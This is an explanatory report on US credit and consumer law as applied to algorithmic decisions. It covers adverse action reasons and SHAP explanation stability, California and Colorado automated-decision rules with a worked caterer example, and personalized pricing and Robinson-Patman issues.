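The sample business form lists three possible reasons: insufficient collateral, "lack of established earnings record", and slow or past-due trade or loan payments. A Larkmoor employee looking at the scorecard might well choose the last two.

Neither reason is quite accurate. The scorecard counts years in business, not earnings, so a restaurant that received the second reason might waste time sending in its tax returns. The third could suggest a problem with a bank loan, although Larkmoor looked only at its own invoices. "Length of time in business" and "late payment of our invoices" would be better.

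The CFPB warns in the appendix that a creditor doesn't comply by checking the closest reason on the form. In its example, a lender that considers references only from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references", because an applicant who read the second phrase might supply a reference that the lender would ignore. The household form has no entry for the payment records of nearby businesses, and "length of residence" would be plainly wrong, so Larkmoor would have to write in its own reason.

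A creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. It can give "length of time in business" as a reason without saying how many years would have been enough.

### Why complexity is no defense

If Larkmoor replaced the scorecard with thousands of decision trees, its staff might no longer be able to tell why a restaurant was turned down. In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular, a type of guidance document, saying that a creditor could not excuse a violation because its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. A second circular, in 2023, dealt with the sample forms. It warned, for instance, that "purchasing history" would probably be too vague if a lender had cut someone's credit limit because of the kinds of shops they used.

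Neither circular remains in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, when the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. The withdrawal was "not necessarily final", according to the notice quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but the bureau decided not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. *Consumer Financial Protection Act*, from the consumer-law center NCLC, points out that the bureau did not dispute the documents' content or conclusions in the notice. The NCLC also advised lawyers in 2025 that they could still use the withdrawn documents in private lawsuits.

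The withdrawal changes little for Larkmoor, because the 2022 circular mostly restated the regulation. Regulation B still requires specific reasons, and telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The official commentary applies to every method of evaluating credit, however complex. The bureau kept all of this when it removed disparate impact from Regulation B in July 2026. A creditor that can't identify the main factors in a refusal therefore can't write a lawful notice, and needs a model it can explain.

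States can enforce the point too. Massachusetts' allegations against the student lender Earnest included sending inaccurate reasons to some rejected applicants.

Losing the 2023 circular matters more, since it was the clearest federal guidance on how much detail a reason needs. Larkmoor's location factor measures the share of other buyers in the same postal code who fell seriously behind on payments. A court might accept "location of business" as the stated reason, because the regulation doesn't require an explanation of how the factor works. "Payment records of other businesses in your postal code" is safer, since it describes what the model scored.

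### Whether computed reasons are reliable

A scorecard adds up its deductions, so each factor has a fixed number of points. In a complex model, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so software has to estimate how much each contributed. The most common tools use *Shapley values*, an idea from game theory. The software starts with a reference applicant and switches the factors, one at a time, to the rejected applicant's values. It records how much each switch changes the score, repeats this in every possible order, and averages the changes for each factor. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a version for adverse action notices, and the bank later applied for a patent on it.

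Shanklin and colleagues show that this method can hide a useful reason. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Whichever of the two the software switches second gets the whole 4, so each averages 2. If late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, a notice with room for two reasons would name those and omit the pair that together added 4.

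Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor listed in the notice. If the figure for credit use was a credit bureau's mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also omit factors that matter. If an applicant has two problems and the model imposes a single penalty for having either or both, correcting one doesn't remove the penalty, so neither would be listed.

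The choice of reference applicant also matters more in a complex model than in a scorecard. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated five sets of 300,000 credit records, so that they would know each applicant's true risk, and trained a model made of decision trees. For each set, they computed reasons for 400 rejections by comparing each rejected applicant with 50 who had narrowly passed.

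When they replaced a random selection of those 50 with the ones most similar to the rejected applicant, the leading reason changed for 32 percent of applicants, even though the model and the applicants' records stayed the same. Errors in the model mattered much less. The leading reason matched the one from the true risk formula for 93 percent of applicants.

One of their applicants had a seriously overdue account and was using 53 percent of her credit limit. When she was compared with a random selection, who used as much of their credit on average, the main reason was late payment. The most similar applicants had all also paid late but used only 27 percent of their limits, so comparing her with them made credit use the main reason. The researchers chose this case because the change was unusually large, and simulated records can't show how often real notices would change.

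Still, the finding creates a legal risk. The official commentary accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of its two examples, and a method that changes the leading reason for a third of applicants might not qualify. Larkmoor would be safer using a broad group of applicants who just passed, since good-faith compliance with the commentary protects a creditor from civil liability. It should also choose the group in advance, because picking a different one for each restaurant could let it keep location off almost any notice.

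Some instability arises because trying every order of many factors takes too long, so programs such as SHAP, the most widely used, rely on samples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran the program five times on the same model and the same applicants, drawing a new sample of 100 background records each time. With a neural network and a set of 45,000 credit records, two runs ranked different factors as most important 42.9 percent of the time. A better sampling method reduced that to 32 percent.

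The results were far steadier on a smaller German credit dataset, where the factor that usually ranked first did so in about 96 to 97 percent of runs. A lender therefore has to test its own model. It also can't assume that the ranking of reasons is stable for clear refusals, because the researchers found unstable rankings even for predictions made with very high confidence.

Retraining a model can change the reasons too. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on the records of 30,000 credit-card accounts in Taiwan, changing only the random starting point. The models were almost equally accurate and agreed closely on which factors mattered most and least overall, but agreed less on those in the middle. This suggests that the first reason on a notice may be fairly stable and the third or fourth less so, although the study ranked factors across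 all accounts and did not test the reasons for individual refusals.

Larkmoor can avoid the sampling problem by grouping its inputs. Sudjianto and Burakov used six groups, such as late payments and credit use, so they could calculate the values exactly with 64 model runs per comparison. Grouping loses some precision, because a group's total doesn't show whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit, and the notice has to describe the right one.

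A restaurant can wait up to 60 days before it asks for reasons, and Larkmoor may have retrained its model by then. If Larkmoor calculates the reasons only when the request arrives, they could differ from the reasons for the original refusal. It should calculate them on the day it refuses credit and keep them on file, along with the reference group it used.

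## State rules on profiling and automated decisions

Most state privacy laws give households a limited right to stop a model from scoring them. Federal credit law gives applicants no such right, though it entitles them to reasons after a refusal. From January 1, 2027, California and Colorado will also regulate automated decisions in fields such as lending, housing and employment, and their rules will protect some people who borrow for a business. The two states define an automated decision differently, so one state's rules can cover a refusal that the other's would not.

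### The right to opt out of profiling

Most state privacy laws follow a model that Virginia adopted in 2021. Consumers can tell a company not to profile them for decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Virginia's list of those decisions includes providing or denying loans, housing, insurance, jobs, health care and basic necessities such as food. Iowa's and Utah's privacy laws give no right to opt out of profiling.

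The right to opt out of profiling is weaker than it sounds. A renter has to object before a landlord's software scores her, and she often doesn't know the landlord uses it. Some laws, such as New Hampshire's, cover only "solely automated" decisions, so the landlord may be able to avoid the opt-out by having an employee sign off on each result. Since 2023, Colorado's privacy rules have allowed a company to decline an opt-out only if an employee meaningfully considers the data and has the authority to change the outcome.

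Minnesota's law, in force since July 31, 2025, adds rights that apply after the decision. Suppose a large landlord in Minneapolis rejects a renter because its model puts her income at $3,100 a month. She can question the result, learn the reason for it and review the data used. If feasible, the landlord must also tell her what she could have done to get a different result and what she could do next time, such as finding a guarantor. If the model left out her second job and she earns $4,300, she can have the figure corrected and the decision re-evaluated.

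Connecticut has had a narrower version since July 1, 2026. The state removed "solely" from its opt-out, which now applies to any automated decision with significant effects. People can also question a result, learn the reason for it and review the data where feasible, but the company doesn't have to tell them what would have changed the outcome. They can get a new evaluation based on corrected data only if the decision concerns housing, so people denied insurance or a loan don't have that right.

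These laws do little for borrowers. Most household loans fall under the exemptions for financial data. Business borrowers outside California do not count as consumers, so a caterer in Minneapolis can't use the Minnesota law to question a refusal of trade credit.

### The two regimes that start in January

The board of the California Privacy Protection Agency unanimously approved California's regulations on July 24, 2025, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. An earlier draft referred to artificial intelligence, but the agency removed the term. One commenter feared that companies would escape the rules by calling their algorithms AI. The agency disagreed, because the definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) depends on what the technology does with personal information and not on its name.

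Colorado's 2024 AI act was the first comprehensive state law to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, according to the privacy-law blog Byte Back (2026). Such discrimination included unlawful disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. The legislature delayed the act from February to June 2026 and then replaced it before it took effect. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), senators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 1, it passed 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House, and the governor signed it on May 14.

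According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new act drops the duty of reasonable care and no longer requires risk-management programs or impact assessments. Under the 2024 act, Larkmoor would have had to look for discrimination caused by the postal code in its credit model and take reasonable steps to prevent it. Under the new act, it mainly has to tell applicants about the model and give them a way to challenge a refusal. Older civil-rights laws still apply, but they are usually enforced only after someone complains, and an applicant who sees only her own refusal has little reason to suspect a pattern of discrimination.

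The act leaves many details to rules from the state attorney general's office (the Department of Law), which are due by January 1. The office revised its August draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. As of early December, it does not appear to have adopted final rules, so some of the Colorado duties could still change.

### A reviewer who usually agrees with the score

Mara Quinn runs a one-person catering business as a sole proprietor and asks Larkmoor for a credit account. She paid 3 of her 12 past invoices late, has been in business for three years, and works in a postal code where 8 percent of other buyers became seriously late payers. The credit model estimates her risk at 33 percent, above the 30 percent cut-off. Owen Hale, the credit manager, looks at her application and refuses it. Over the past year, his decisions matched the model's result in 582 of 600 applications,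 or 97 percent.

California's ADMT rules apply only if the model substantially replaces his judgment, which depends on what he does before he agrees, not on that rate. If he understands the score, studies Quinn's invoices and bank statements, and is free to approve her, Larkmoor is not using ADMT and owes her nothing under these rules. If he clears 60 applications an hour, Larkmoor would find it hard to argue that he analyzes them.

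Colorado's act applies if the score "materially influences" the decision, which means it must be more than a *de minimis*, or trivial, factor and must affect the outcome. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings of "de minimis". Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is trifling or incidental, regardless of whether other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, it is de minimis if it is not a substantial factor, as may be the case when independent information played a significantly larger role.

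Under both standards, the score is presumed to be a material influence if it concerns Quinn, Hale saw it before or while deciding, and his decision was consistent with it. Larkmoor could rebut this presumption under Standard 1 by showing that Hale recorded his own judgment before he saw the score. Under Standard 2, it could show that he independently reviewed other substantial information that supported the refusal and had the knowledge and authority to decide.

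The October draft adopts Standard 2, according to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. That brings Colorado closer to California, but the two tests can still give different answers:

| How Hale decides | California | Colorado, under Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts each score after a few seconds | Covered | Covered |
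| Studies the file and gives it the same weight as the score | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Decides mainly on the file and uses the score as a minor check | Not covered | Probably not covered, if Larkmoor can prove it |
| Records a final decision before seeing the score | Not covered | Not covered |

The second row is the hardest case because a score with half the weight looks like a substantial factor, yet Larkmoor could offer every kind of evidence that Standard 2 lists for rebutting the presumption. A final rule could settle this by stating whether careful review is enough or the other information must also outweigh the score.

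The Chamber supports Standard 2 but wants the state to drop the part of the presumption that depends on the reviewer agreeing with the software. Crenshaw argues that this part confuses correlation with causation and applies even to a trained reviewer who reaches the same answer independently. Crenshaw is right about the statistics. If Hale and the model were each right 95 percent of the time and made mistakes independently, they would still agree on about 90 percent of applications (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905).

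Larkmoor could test Hale's independence by hiding the score on a random sample of files. If he matched the model 90 percent of the time without seeing the score and 97 percent of the time after seeing it, the score would be changing about seven in every 100 decisions. Only Larkmoor can run this test, and only it knows how long Hale spends on each file. An applicant or an attorney general would start with almost no evidence, which is a good reason to presume that the score influenced Hale's decisions and let the company disprove it.

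The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* also complains that Colorado's definitions are broader than California's. They are, but the act excludes fraud prevention, as well as spreadsheets that require human analysis and don't use machine learning. Larkmoor probably couldn't use the spreadsheet exclusion by moving its three-input formula to a spreadsheet, because software found the formula's weights by searching past records.

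### What Larkmoor owes a Californian

Suppose Quinn lives in Oakland and Hale accepts the scores without studying the files. Larkmoor's first duty is to notify her before it uses the model. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the notice must appear prominently at or before the point when the company collects the information it plans to process, which for Larkmoor is the credit application page. The notice has to describe the model's purpose, which kinds of personal information affect the score, how Larkmoor uses the score, what any human reviewer does, and how the company would assess people who opt out. A notice that said only "We use automated tools to make decisions" would be too vague.

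Quinn can then opt out, and Larkmoor would have to assess her application another way. If the model has already started processing her information, the company must stop within 15 business days. Some decisions about admissions, hiring, work assignments and pay are exempt if the tool works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate, but these exceptions do not cover credit.

Larkmoor can offer an appeal instead of an opt-out. The appeal must go to a person who understands the score, considers whatever Quinn submits and has the authority to overturn the refusal. This will often leave fewer applications to review by hand. If 300 Californians apply and a tenth opt out, Hale has 30 to review. If Larkmoor offers appeals instead, refuses 100 of the 300 and a tenth of those appeal, he has 10. A company that gave every applicant this kind of review from the start would not be using ADMT.

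Quinn also has a right of access, whether or not Larkmoor approves her. If she asks, Larkmoor must explain the purpose of the model, how it processed her information, what score it produced and how the score affected the decision. The company generally has 45 days to respond, which may be extended by another 45, and it does not have to reveal trade secrets. Unlike the notice, this explanation must be specific to Quinn. Larkmoor would tell her that the model estimated her risk at 33 percent based on her late invoices, years in business and postal code.

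The right to correct data comes from California's general privacy law, not the ADMT rules. If Larkmoor wrongly recorded one of Quinn's payments as late, she can have the record fixed, but the ADMT rules don't expressly require the company to run the model again. She would do better to raise the mistake in an appeal, if Larkmoor offers one.

Larkmoor must also prepare a risk assessment, which Quinn will not see. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describes this as a duty to document the risks of a new high-risk use of personal information before it begins. Larkmoor must describe the model's logic and output, weigh the model's benefits against possible harm to applicants, including discrimination, and list its safeguards.

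If the company was using the credit model before 2026, it has until December 31, 2027, to finish the assessment. It must review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. It must keep each assessment for five years or as long as it uses the model, whichever is longer. The first summaries are due to the agency by April 1, 2028.

These rules may help household borrowers less than business owners, because California exempts data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes most of the information a lender collects for a personal loan. Someone seeking a car loan from a bank, for example, may get no notice about automated decisionmaking technology.

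### What Larkmoor owes a Coloradan

If Quinn lives in Denver, she has no right under the new act to opt out of the score. Larkmoor must still notify her before using it, but a prominent link next to the credit application is enough if it states that the company uses ADMT in credit decisions and how to find out more.

It is not entirely certain that the act protects business borrowers. Quinn's case is stronger under the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), because it defines a financial or lending service to include any "extension of credit or a loan", without limiting this to households.

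#### The explanation within 30 days

Colorado requires more than California after a refusal. Within 30 days, Larkmoor must send Quinn a plain-language description of the decision and the model's part in it, even if she doesn't ask for it. Under federal law, she gets written reasons for a refusal of trade credit only if she requests them.

The August draft goes well beyond the statute by requiring the letter to give the principal reasons for the refusal, disclose the score and identify the data behind it. Larkmoor could tell Quinn that its software estimated a 33 percent chance of serious late payment, that a credit manager reviewed the estimate, and that the main reasons were her late invoices and the payment records of other businesses in her postal code. The letter should include both reasons, because a modest improvement in either figure would have brought her estimated risk below the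 cut-off. Under the draft, a company that can't explain how its model influenced a decision would be in violation, so the model's complexity would not be an excuse, just as it isn't under federal credit law.

The act's disclosure section does not use the phrase "principal reasons", so a company could argue that the attorney general has gone beyond the statute. The office can reasonably reply that the legislature directed it to clarify these disclosures so that consumers receive "meaningful and understandable information", and that a letter describing a model's role without giving reasons would hardly meet that goal.

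The August draft is more lenient than the act in one respect. The act lets lenders combine the state and federal notices if the combined notice also meets Colorado's requirements. The draft would accept a federal notice that adds only information about the model and the applicant's rights, without describing the decision or the model's role. That makes sense for a personal loan, where the federal notice gives reasons or explains how to get them, but the federal notice to Quinn might do neither. Larkmoor should include the full Colorado description in any case, because a rule cannot excuse it from the statute.

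The letter must also tell Quinn how to learn the model's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of the personal data it used. The October draft requires companies to name every source, including data brokers, and presumes they know where their vendors get data. Crenshaw calls naming every source unworkable for companies with many vendors and wants them to disclose only categories, such as "public records". But then Quinn couldn't correct an error at a data broker, because she wouldn't know which broker to contact. The Chamber's objection to the presumption is stronger, since a small company may have no way to find out where a broker's supplier got its data.

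#### Correcting the data

Quinn can ask for the data that Larkmoor used and correct factual errors in it. The act doesn't let her correct opinions, predictions or scores, so she can't just demand a lower risk estimate. She can, however, correct what went into it. Suppose one of her three late payments arrived on time and Larkmoor posted it to the wrong account. Her share of late invoices falls from 25 percent to about 17 percent:

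z = −1.5 + 4 × 0.167 − 0.2 × 3 + 5 × 0.08 = −1.03

Quinn's risk drops from 33 percent to 26 percent, and she qualifies for a $5,000 limit. The August draft would let her have the decision made again with the corrected record. Under the draft, her word would also be enough to establish that the figure was wrong if it came from a data broker and Larkmoor had no documents to support it.

The Chamber objects to giving applicants their scores, because competitors or fraudsters could use them to work out how a model operates. Quinn's score alone would reveal little about the model, though thousands of scores might reveal a lot. If other companies hold the relevant data, the October draft would give Larkmoor 15 days to send Quinn a list of those companies and the kinds of data each one has. The Chamber opposes that deadline and prefers 45 days, which the draft already allows for other requests.

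#### Human review

Quinn can also ask to have a person reconsider the refusal, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not default to the model's output. The August draft would generally bar Hale from reviewing the refusal because he made the original decision, and would also exclude anyone who works under him. It would bar ADMT from assisting with the review and give Larkmoor 45 days to answer with reasons specific to Quinn's evidence.

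Larkmoor would have to prove that a review isn't commercially reasonable. The factors listed in the draft include the harm to the applicant, the company's size and the cost of the review. If 40 people a year asked for a review and each review took two hours at $60 an hour, the total would be $4,800. A company with $40 million in revenue would struggle to prove that this was unreasonable. A review is presumed reasonable if the refusal is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing.

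One example in the August draft would weaken this right for many borrowers. In it, a store's model rejects a shopper who applies for the store's credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the store's threshold. The draft does not require the reviewer to look at the underlying evidence. By that reasoning, Larkmoor could answer Quinn by checking only that 33 is more than 30. That is hard to reconcile with the act's definition, which requires a reviewer to consider primary evidence.

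Quinn would have a better chance if she told Larkmoor what the model had missed, such as a new contract to cater a weekly event. Under the draft, a reviewer should usually consider additional evidence when the model lacked important information. The Chamber thinks the October version is still too prescriptive and wants to keep only the act's requirements. That would give companies more freedom but remove the response deadline, which isn't in the act.

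#### Records

Larkmoor must keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years after each decision. These records may include the model's version and change log. The August draft would add a file on every human review, with the reviewer's name and training, the evidence considered and a written justification. Larkmoor should also keep Hale's original notes, because they may be its only proof that he did more than accept the score.

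### When a price counts as a decision

A higher price can trigger Colorado's act only if the service is in a field the act covers and the price is reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny someone's access to it. Suppose Larkmoor approves Quinn for $5,000 of credit over two months. Caterers with similar records pay a fee of 1 percent a month, or $100 in total, but the model sets hers at 5 percent a month, or $500. A fee that large could easily make her give up the credit, so Larkmoor should treat it as an adverse outcome and send the explanation. A fee of $110 probably wouldn't change her decision.

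The August draft applies the same idea to housing. In one example, a landlord's model sets a tenant's security deposit at two months' rent instead of one. The tenant still gets the apartment if she can find the money, but many people can't. Insurance is simpler because the act lists pricing as part of that field. However, insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on algorithms and consumer data count as compliant in their insurance business.

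California's rules define a significant decision as one that results in the "provision or denial" of a listed service. If one score determines both whether Quinn gets credit and what it costs, the rules apply. If Larkmoor has already approved her and a second model sets only the fee, Larkmoor could argue that setting the fee neither provides nor denies a service. That argument would be weak if the fee was so high that no caterer would pay it. It would not work for pay, because the rules list compensation for employees and contractors separately.

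Neither regime covers ordinary retail prices, because retail is not a listed field. This is true even if a higher price means a café can't afford a $6,000 oven. Colorado's act also excludes advertising, search results and differentiated product recommendations.

Financing can bring a retail sale under the act. If Larkmoor used a model to choose which Colorado shoppers could pay for the oven in 12 installments, the shoppers it turned down would have the same rights as Quinn. The act would still not cover the price of the oven itself.

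### Splitting responsibility with a vendor

Larkmoor built its credit model for its own use, so under Colorado's act it is a deployer and not a developer. If it licensed the model to another wholesaler, it would become a developer as well. Developers must give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses, its known limits, the kinds of data used to train it, and how to monitor it and carry out human review. They must also report material updates and keep records for three years.

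The August draft would require a firm that builds a credit tool on another company's language model to obtain that model's documentation, as far as possible, and pass it on. The act is less clear about vendors that run a model themselves and send a lender only the scores. The Colorado Department of Law asked for comments on who should send the notices in such cases. Larkmoor would be wise to assume that it must send them, since it makes the credit decision, and to require the vendor by contract to supply the information in time for the 30-day deadline.

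The act also divides fault in lawsuits brought under state anti-discrimination law. Suppose Quinn wins $200,000 because a model Larkmoor licensed from a vendor discriminated against her. If the court finds the vendor 60 percent at fault and Larkmoor 40 percent, the vendor's share is $120,000 and Larkmoor's is $80,000. The act does not create joint liability. Unless existing law provides for it, Quinn could lose the vendor's share if the vendor went bankrupt.

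A vendor is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the vendor intended, marketed or contracted for. If the documentation limited the tool to large restaurant chains and Larkmoor used it on sole proprietors, Larkmoor would bear the fault alone. Vendors therefore have a reason to describe their products narrowly, and Larkmoor has a reason to compare the documentation with the sales pitch.

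Software contracts often make the customer pay for claims against the vendor. Colorado's act voids such an indemnity where it would cover a company's own part in a violation of state anti-discrimination law. Larkmoor's promise to pay the vendor's $120,000 would be unenforceable, and so would the vendor's promise to pay Larkmoor's $80,000. Either company can still buy insurance. The act makes an exception for a vendor that supplied the required documentation and whose customer then used the system for an unintended purpose.

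The wording refers to violations of Colorado law, so the act does not appear to void an indemnity for a federal claim under Section 1981. A discrimination lawsuit often includes both state and federal claims, and the two companies could argue over which one a settlement was meant to resolve.

California's ADMT rules have no similar system for dividing fault. The company that uses the technology must provide the notices, opt-outs and explanations, even if a vendor built it. But a business that supplies ADMT to another business for significant decisions must give that customer the facts it needs for a risk assessment.

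### Enforcement and the dispute over timing

A violation of Colorado's act is a deceptive trade practice, which can cost up to $20,000 under the state's consumer protection law. The attorney general usually has to allow 60 days to fix a violation, and Larkmoor could send a late explanation in that time. It would have more trouble making up for not providing a human review that Quinn needed before her busiest month.

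The attorney general can skip the 60 days if no fix seems possible or if the company violated the act knowingly or repeatedly, and the 60-day requirement expires on January 1, 2030. The act doesn't define "repeatedly", so it is unclear whether the exception would apply if one faulty template produced hundreds of late or missing notices, as it could. The Chamber wants the rules to limit the exception to systemic or uncorrected violations, which would be a sensible clarification.

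Business groups' most urgent complaint is that companies have too little time to comply. At the October hearing, groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for changes to the draft and objected to the tight schedule, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber wants the rules to apply no earlier than 12 months after the state publishes them. Failing that, it wants the state to phase in the hardest duties, such as human review. The attorney general's office kept the January 1 date but wrote that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

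Crenshaw points out that such a statement doesn't bind the office later. This matters because Attorney General Phil Weiser's second and final term ends in January, and his successor may have other priorities. Delaying the rules would not suspend the act, so Larkmoor would still owe Quinn an explanation from January 1, with less guidance on how to write it.

Consumer advocates, by contrast, think the draft is too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay jointly called it a positive step but urged stronger rules. At the hearing, EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the provisions would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

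Standard 2 shows why that worry is realistic. If Larkmoor decided that Hale's review made the score a minor factor, it would send Quinn no explanation and offer her no appeal. She might never learn that a model had scored her, and she couldn't sue under the act to find out. Only the attorney general could check Larkmoor's account of how Hale works. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, enough for about 0.4 of a full-time employee.

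## Prices set from personal data

California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions don't cover ordinary retail prices, so the main limits on Larkmoor's pricing model come from newer laws specifically about pricing. New York State requires sellers to tell shoppers when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price. Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey, Seattle and New York City have passed bans on setting prices this way, though three of the five apply mainly to groceries. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no power to ban the practice outright, but it has proposed a policy against keeping it secret.

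### Why two buyers pay different prices

*Personalized pricing*, which critics call surveillance pricing, means setting a person's price from data about that person. Prices also differ for other reasons, and which laws apply depends on the reason.

| Practice | Example at Larkmoor | Main law |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized pricing | A shopper who rarely compares prices sees $120 for a pan; another sees $100 | Section 5 of the FTC Act; New York's disclosure law; state and city bans |
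| Dynamic pricing | Every shopper pays $130 in the December rush | Few limits, apart from price-gouging laws during emergencies |
| Random price test | Software shows each visitor $110 or $120 by chance | Section 5, if Larkmoor misleads shoppers |
| Loyalty discount | Members of a free club pay $108 | Mostly exempt from the bans, on conditions |
| Shared pricing algorithm | Larkmoor and its rivals feed confidential prices into one vendor's software | Federal and state antitrust law |
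| Different wholesale prices | Two competing shops pay different prices for the same pans | Robinson-Patman Act |

Labels can mislead, so the data used to set a price matters more than what the pricing is called. The Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026) uses "dynamic pricing" to mean a price set for one consumer from that person's data, which most people would call personalized pricing. None of the bans apply if Larkmoor raises the price of every pan in December because stock is low, but it is personalizing prices if it raises them only for shoppers whose browsing suggests they need a pan by Christmas.

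Random price tests are a close case because a website usually stores an identifier on each visitor's device so that she sees the same price when she comes back. The identifier doesn't decide which price she gets, so the test probably falls outside the laws on personal data. That changes if Larkmoor shows the higher price only to past customers.

Shared pricing algorithms can raise prices even without data about customers. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Two wholesalers don't break it just by licensing the same software, but the risk of a violation grows if the software pools their confidential prices and both agree to follow its recommendations. Since January 2026, California has prohibited companies from coercing others into adopting prices recommended by a shared algorithm. In July, New Jersey barred landlords from using software that recommends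 rents based on competing landlords' private data, according to The Jersey Vindicator.

### Competing business buyers and the Robinson-Patman Act

The state pricing laws mainly protect household shoppers. A business that pays more than its rivals has to rely on the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which Congress passed because chain stores were getting lower prices than small grocers. The act prohibits a seller from charging competing buyers different prices for goods of the same grade and quality where the difference may harm competition. It doesn't cover services or help household shoppers, who don't compete with each other.

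Suppose two kitchen shops across the street from each other in Kansas City, Missouri, each buy 1,000 pans a year from Larkmoor to resell. Larkmoor's model predicts that one of them, Bell Kitchen, won't check other wholesalers, so Larkmoor charges Bell $84 a pan and the other shop $72. Bell pays $12,000 a year more for the same pans, and its neighbor can undercut it.

Bell has a plausible claim. At least one of the sales must cross a state line, and both do because the pans come from Denver. In *FTC v. Morton Salt* (1948), the Supreme Court allowed courts to infer harm to competition when some competing resellers paid substantially more than others over time. To recover damages, Bell would also have to prove its own losses, such as sales that went to its neighbor. It could then collect three times those losses.

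Larkmoor has two main defenses. It can charge less where a buyer costs less to serve, but only by the amount it saves. If the neighbor's larger deliveries save $3 a pan, this defense covers only $3 of the $12 difference. Larkmoor can also match a competitor's price in good faith. A rival wholesaler's written quote of $72 would be good evidence, but a model's prediction that the neighbor might leave would be much weaker, since it doesn't show that anyone offered a lower price.

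Restaurants have a harder time using the Robinson-Patman Act. It covers goods sold for use as well as resale, so the hotel group that Larkmoor quoted $6,300 for a $5,900 oven isn't automatically excluded. But the group would need to show that the extra $400 affected competition with other hotels, which is unlikely for a single oven. Public enforcement is also rare. The FTC brought no case under the act for more than 20 years before it sued the alcohol distributor Southern Glazer's in December 2024.

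### What the pricing studies found

In a study published in December 2025, Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, recruited 437 volunteers to fill identical grocery baskets at the same time on Instacart, a grocery-delivery service. The researchers kept 193 of the volunteers in the analysis. About three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, with differences of up to 23 percent, and basket totals varied by an average of about 7 percent, according to *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026).

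Because everyone shopped at the same time, changes in demand over time can't explain the price differences. The study is good evidence of secret price testing but weak evidence of personalized pricing, since it didn't establish that Instacart had used anyone's personal data. Instacart said that it assigned shoppers to test groups at random and doesn't use personal, demographic or behavioral information to set item prices. To check that, researchers would have to find out whether shoppers with particular histories consistently paid more.

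Shoppers may object to both. The researchers surveyed 2,240 adults in September 2025, and 72 percent of those who had used Instacart in the past year didn't want it to charge people different prices for any reason. After the investigation, Instacart stopped offering the technology that had allowed different prices for the same Target and Costco groceries at the same time.

In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies that supply pricing tools, including Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase, Accenture and McKinsey, to hand over information, according to the Star Tribune's *FTC orders 8 companies to provide information on 'surveillance pricing' practices*. The orders covered the data the companies collected, how their algorithms worked and how the tools affected prices, according to Mondaq's *Amidst Uncertainty From FTC, States Zero In On Dynamic And Algorithmic Pricing*.

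In January 2025, FTC staff published early findings that retailers could set individual prices using location, demographics, browsing and shopping history, and details as small as mouse movements or items left in an online cart, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). The vendors of these pricing tools had at least 250 clients, including grocery stores. The findings came mostly from documents about what the tools can do, so they don't show how often retailers charge individuals different prices or how much more anyone pays.

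The clearest evidence on who gains and loses comes from an experiment on business customers, reported in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023). The economists Dubé and Misra worked with ZipRecruiter, an online recruiting company that had been charging small employers $99 a month. They first showed each of nearly 8,000 prospective customers one of ten randomly assigned prices, from $19 to $399. They used the results and the information employers had entered at registration to estimate how each kind of customer would respond to each price. They then tested their personalized prices on a new group.

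Dubé and Misra estimated that the best single price would raise profit by 55 percent over the old one, and that personalized prices would add another 19 percent. More than 60 percent of customers would pay less under personalized prices than under the best single price. Yet total customer surplus would fall. Surplus is what customers would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay. For example, if six customers save $10 each and four pay $20 more each, most are better off but the group loses $20.

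Businesses sometimes cite the 60 percent figure as a benefit of personalization, but it compares personalized prices with the best single price, which was far above the old $99. Many of the customers who "paid less" would therefore still have paid more than before the experiment. The figure also comes from one company selling to employers, and grocery shoppers may behave differently.

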